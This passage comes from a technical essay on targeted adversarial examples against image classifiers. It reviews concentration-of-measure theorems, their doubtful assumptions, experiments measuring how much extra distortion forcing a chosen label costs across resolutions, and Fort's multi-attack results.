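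Participants chose the target category 60 per cent of the time when an adversarially trained network guided the change within an L2 budget of 30, or about 20 brightness steps per value. Guessing would give about 11 per cent. Changes guided by the ordinary network had no targeted effect on people, and neither did blending in a real picture of the target within the same budget, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the result. When the aim was only to move people off the source category, about 90 per cent of answers changed.

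A high targeted success rate against such a network at a budget of 30 would therefore be poor evidence of adversarial examples, because a person would also give many of the altered pictures the target label. Smaller budgets leave some room for real adversarial examples. Gaziv and colleagues found that it typically took about twice as large a change to disrupt people's answers as much as the adversarially trained network's, so some changes fool the network but not most people. However, that result comes from an untargeted test, so it doesn't show that such changes can reach every target label.

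### A theorem about reaching every label

Certificates and impossible labels are properties of particular classifiers, but theorists have also studied whether the geometry of images makes every classifier vulnerable. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved a result of this kind for untargeted attacks in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended it to targeted attacks in 2026.

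An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube with side 1. The classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label. The cube has a volume of 1, so a region's volume is the share of all possible images that it contains. Almost all possible images look like random noise.

The proof relies on a property of such cubes called concentration of measure. Take any region that fills at least half the cube. The share of the cube more than ε away from it, in L2 distance, is at most

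exp(−πε²).

For ε = 1 this is 4.3 per cent, and for ε = 1.5 it is 0.09 per cent. The limit is the same in any number of dimensions, although typical distances within the cube grow with the dimension. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, two random points are typically about 158 apart, yet more than 95 per cent of the cube lies within 1 of any region that fills half of it.

An untargeted attack can end at any image whose label differs from the source label. These images normally fill more than half the cube, so almost every point is close to one of them. The region for a single target label may be much smaller, so the proof first has to enlarge it. Let V₀ be a lower bound on the volume of every label's region.

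1. Enlarge the target's region by a distance ε₀, chosen so that exp(−πε₀²) is less than V₀. The enlarged region must fill at least half the cube. If it didn't, the rest of the cube would fill more than half, and at most exp(−πε₀²) of the cube would be more than ε₀ away from that rest. But the target's whole region is more than ε₀ away from it, so the target's volume would be less than V₀, which contradicts the definition of V₀.
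2. Enlarge the region by a further ε. Since it already fills half the cube, all but exp(−πε²) of the cube now lies within ε + ε₀ of the target's original region.
3. Assume that images with a given source label are spread out, so that their probability density never exceeds some number U. The probability that such an image falls in the part left over is then at most U·exp(−πε²).

So, with a probability of at least 1 − U·exp(−πε²), either the classifier already gives the image the target label or a change of at most ε + ε₀ makes it do so. The untargeted argument gives nearly the same guarantee for a change of ε. Choosing the label therefore costs the attacker an extra distance of

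ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π).

This distance grows very slowly as the target's region shrinks.

| Smallest region's share of the cube (V₀) | Extra distance ε₀ |
|---|---|
| 1/15 | 0.93 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.48 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 2.10 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 8.56 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure distortion by the mean squared error γ, which equals ε²/n. A targeted attack needs (1 + ε₀/ε)² times the mean squared error of an untargeted one, though their formal statement doubles the extra term as a safety margin. For a fixed γ, ε = √(nγ) grows with the number of pixel values while ε₀ stays the same, so the factor approaches 1. If the assumptions held, an attacker could force any label on almost any sufficiently large image with little more distortion than an untargeted attack needs, which would be very close to the single-budget claim.

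### Whether the assumptions hold

The theorem requires V₀ to stay fixed as images get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this reasonable. They argue that the regions of m labels have an average volume of 1/m, and that an accurate classifier must give each label a non-negligible part of the cube. The average is right, but a classifier could label all real photographs correctly and still give a single label to almost all of the noise that fills the rest of the cube, leaving the other labels with tiny regions.

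Shafahi and colleagues mention a related defense, a classifier that can answer "don't know". If it gives this answer for most of the cube, the regions for its ordinary labels can be very small. An attacker could still easily push an image into "don't know", so untargeted attacks would still work, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that the attacker can reach any other label.

The assumption about density is less plausible. If all the images with some label lie in a region of volume v, their density must reach at least 1/v somewhere, so U is at least 1/v. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes for three image collections. For each label, they drew a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and expressed the box's volume as exp(−λn). If λ stays above some positive constant as n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially.

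The average λ for photographs of vegetable seeds was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. The second figure corresponds to a volume of roughly 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰. The guarantee is useful only if πγ exceeds λ, which at 96 by 96 requires a mean squared error above 0.93. By comparison, two images of pure random noise differ by only about 0.17, and the attacks in the same paper succeeded with errors below 0.005. The paper concludes that the theory makes no useful prediction for images this localised.

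These volumes are rough estimates. The collection has only 300 photographs of each kind of seed, so the researchers made about 30,000 altered copies per label by flipping, cropping and filtering. That is barely more than the 27,648 dimensions of the largest images. Such a sample probably understates how much real seed pictures vary. But for the untargeted bound to hold at the measured distortions, λ would have to be below about 0.002, and the lowest estimate for any label in the three collections was 0.66.

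Localisation also makes robust classifiers possible in principle. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a classifier can withstand changes of size ε only if the images of at least one label are concentrated in an exponentially small volume. They also give a sufficient condition for robustness. If almost all of each label's images lie in their own set, and these sets are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can assign each label to every point within ε of that label's set. No change within ε would then force any wrong label, except on a small share of images.

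The proof by Pal and colleagues shows that high dimension alone isn't enough to prove the single-budget claim. However, it doesn't provide a practical way to find the kind of classifier it describes, and nobody knows whether natural images with different labels are far enough apart.

Shafahi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the L2 distance at which every possible classifier becomes vulnerable, so the mean squared error at that limit stays the same. But ordinary classifiers trained on the enlarged digits were easier to fool, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. If less distortion is needed at higher resolution, the cause could therefore be how networks learn rather than geometry.

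### Seeds, dishes and image generators

Since the theorem can't settle what happens with real pictures, the experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have to stand on their own. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has pictures made by ten image generators, and the classifier has to name the generator.

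They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side to vary the number of pixel values while keeping the content the same. At each resolution they trained four architectures in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoising step. This produced 192 networks across the three collections.

They attacked all of these with an untargeted version of PGD, looking for the smallest change that worked, and recorded the mean squared error needed to misclassify 90 per cent of images. They then ran targeted attacks on the most robust network for each collection and resolution, aiming at every label in turn and leaving out images the network already gave that label. The table shows the targeted error divided by the untargeted error.

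| Collection | Target | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

Forcing a chosen label became relatively easier between 64 and 400 pixels on VegSeed and Food-30. On ResynthDB, the ratios fell at first and then rose to slightly above their starting values. For the hardest target, the ratio rose between 256 and 400 pixels in all three collections.

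The paper also reports that the absolute gap between targeted and untargeted error shrank in every case as resolution increased. Its own figures show one exception, the hardest target on ResynthDB, where the gap grew from 0.0000176 at 256 pixels to 0.0000180 at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say the ratios are irregular because the changes at high resolution are tiny, which makes the ratios sensitive to numerical noise.

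A change of network may matter just as much. The most robust network for ResynthDB was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256, and a CLIP-based classifier with JPEG compression at 400. Each jump in the ratio coincides with a change of network. The network for VegSeed also changed after 64 pixels. Food-30 is the best evidence for the trend because its average ratio fell at every step while the design stayed the same, an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

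The attack settings may inflate all the ratios somewhat. The researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted attacks but fixed it at 0.01 for the targeted ones, so the targeted search may have missed some smaller changes.

They also attacked every pair of source and target separately, 1,170 pairs at each resolution over the three collections, and reported that none was practically unattainable. This supports the "every label" claim unusually directly, because it covers both whole lists of labels and networks chosen for their robustness. But the paper omits the results for individual pairs. A pair can also count as attainable even if the attack fails on some of its images, so the result doesn't establish the claim for every image.

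Some of the changes were large enough that they might affect what a person sees. For the hardest VegSeed target at 64 pixels, the mean squared error was 0.00417, or about 16 brightness steps per value. That is close to the roughly 20 steps Gaziv and colleagues used to change people's answers, though their pictures were larger and showed other things. At 400 pixels, the hardest target took only about three steps.

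### Comparing the bound with the measurements

Although its assumptions fail, the theorem might still roughly describe the extra distance needed to reach a target label. With 15 labels, V₀ can be at most 1/15, since the smallest region can't be larger than the average. This most favourable value gives an extra distance of 0.93.

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and the untargeted error on VegSeed was 0.000667, an L2 distance of 2.86. The theoretical factor is therefore (1 + 0.93/2.86)², or about 1.75, while the measured factor was 3.82. At 400 pixels the untargeted distance is 4.55, which gives a theoretical factor of about 1.45, while the measured factor was 2.25. The theory correctly predicts a smaller factor at 400 pixels, but choosing a label increased the error much more than it predicts at both sizes.

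The comparison is loose because the theorem relates two guaranteed distances, while the experiments measured the smallest changes an attack could find. Subtracting the untargeted L2 distance from the targeted one is a more direct check. If the theory fit the results well, the difference would be about the same at every resolution.

| Collection | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 | Theory, with equal regions |
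|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.73 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 0.93 |
| Food-30 | 1.74 | 2.11 | 2.93 | 3.24 | 1.04 |
| ResynthDB | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 1.22 | 0.86 |

The differences for VegSeed have no clear trend but are two to three times the predicted value. Those for ResynthDB are close to the predicted value at the three lower resolutions. On Food-30, where the average ratio fell most steadily, the extra distance nearly doubled. The ratio still fell because the untargeted distance grew even faster, from 1.97 to 5.21, and the theorem doesn't predict that combination.

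These distances also show that attacks get easier at higher resolution only in the sense that each value changes less. On VegSeed, the untargeted mean squared error fell to about a fifteenth between 64 and 400 pixels, but the total L2 distance rose by more than half because the larger image has 39 times as many values. The change per value is probably what matters to a viewer, but an attacker with a fixed limit on L2 distance would find the larger images harder.

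The theorem is even less help with ImageNet. With 1,000 labels, V₀ is at most 1/1,000 and the extra distance is at least 1.48. That alone is more than Carlini and Wagner's average distortion of 0.96. Shafahi and colleagues give a sharper inequality for small regions, which lowers the extra distance to 1.23, but this is still too large to explain why 0.96 was enough.

For L∞ budgets, the same inequality gives an extra distance of 0.60 with only 15 labels. A distance of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture grey, so the guarantee has no practical meaning here.

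### One change for many images and labels

The arrangement of the regions might explain why so many labels are close by, if volume doesn't. Fort (2023) explores this arrangement in *Multi-attacks* by giving many images their own target labels and looking for a single perturbation that sends each image to its target. A universal perturbation, by contrast, tends to push most images to the same dominant label.

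The method is an ordinary targeted cross-entropy attack, except that it adds the same perturbation to every image in a batch and follows the gradient of the batch's average loss. Fort attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels and randomly chosen ImageNet labels as targets. After 200 steps, a single perturbation made the model give every image its target label in batches of up to about 160.

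If one shared change can send each image to its target, a change made for that image alone can too. The attack reached all 160 random targets, which by the formula for runs of successes gives an upper bound of about 1.9 per cent on the share of such image-target pairs that resist. But the attack set no fixed limit on the size of the change, and Fort describes the largest changes to single values as pretty large compared with the usual limit of 8/255. So the result supports the "random label" claim only if "close" is defined generously.

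Larger batches produced more successes in total but no longer reached every target. Fort suspects that the search then concentrates on the easier images. If so, the number of successes in a large batch overstates how many images one change can control when the attacker can't choose the images.

Fort uses the batch size to estimate how many separate label regions surround each image. In his simple model, a random change sends each image to a random label, so it hits all k targets with probability 1/1,000ᵏ. There must therefore be about 1,000ᵏ different regions to try before one hit can be expected. For k = 100 this gives 10³⁰⁰, and he summarizes the estimate as a number with on the order of a hundred digits or more. He concludes that a defender can't hope to add all these neighbouring images to the training data with correct labels.

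A simpler arrangement could also produce multi-attacks. If the logits were linear around each image, with different gradients for different images, each image would have at most 1,000 regions around it, one per label. Forcing a target on one image means satisfying 999 inequalities, one for each rival label, and P has 150,528 values to adjust. If the inequalities are independent, one perturbation can satisfy them all for 150 images. The success of multi-attacks alone therefore can't establish the enormous count of regions.

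The linear account predicts that the number of images should grow with the number of pixels, but Fort found that it seemed to grow only with the logarithm of the resolution.

Another of Fort's experiments gives better evidence that the regions are intricate. He looked for two perturbations that define a plane through the space of images, and chose a target label for each of 288 grid points on it. On the resulting plane, the points labelled "laptop" spell the letters AGI, and on a background of "daisy" the points labelled "turtle" trace the outline of a tortoise. With linear logits, each label's region would be convex, so it could not form an outline or three separate letters. The regions of a real network bend around and between one another, at least at these distances.

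The number of images a single perturbation can control also depends on the model. When Fort averaged the logits of several small CIFAR-10 networks, the number fell as he added networks. The number rose when he trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images with randomly shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorize each image instead of learning what the images have in common.
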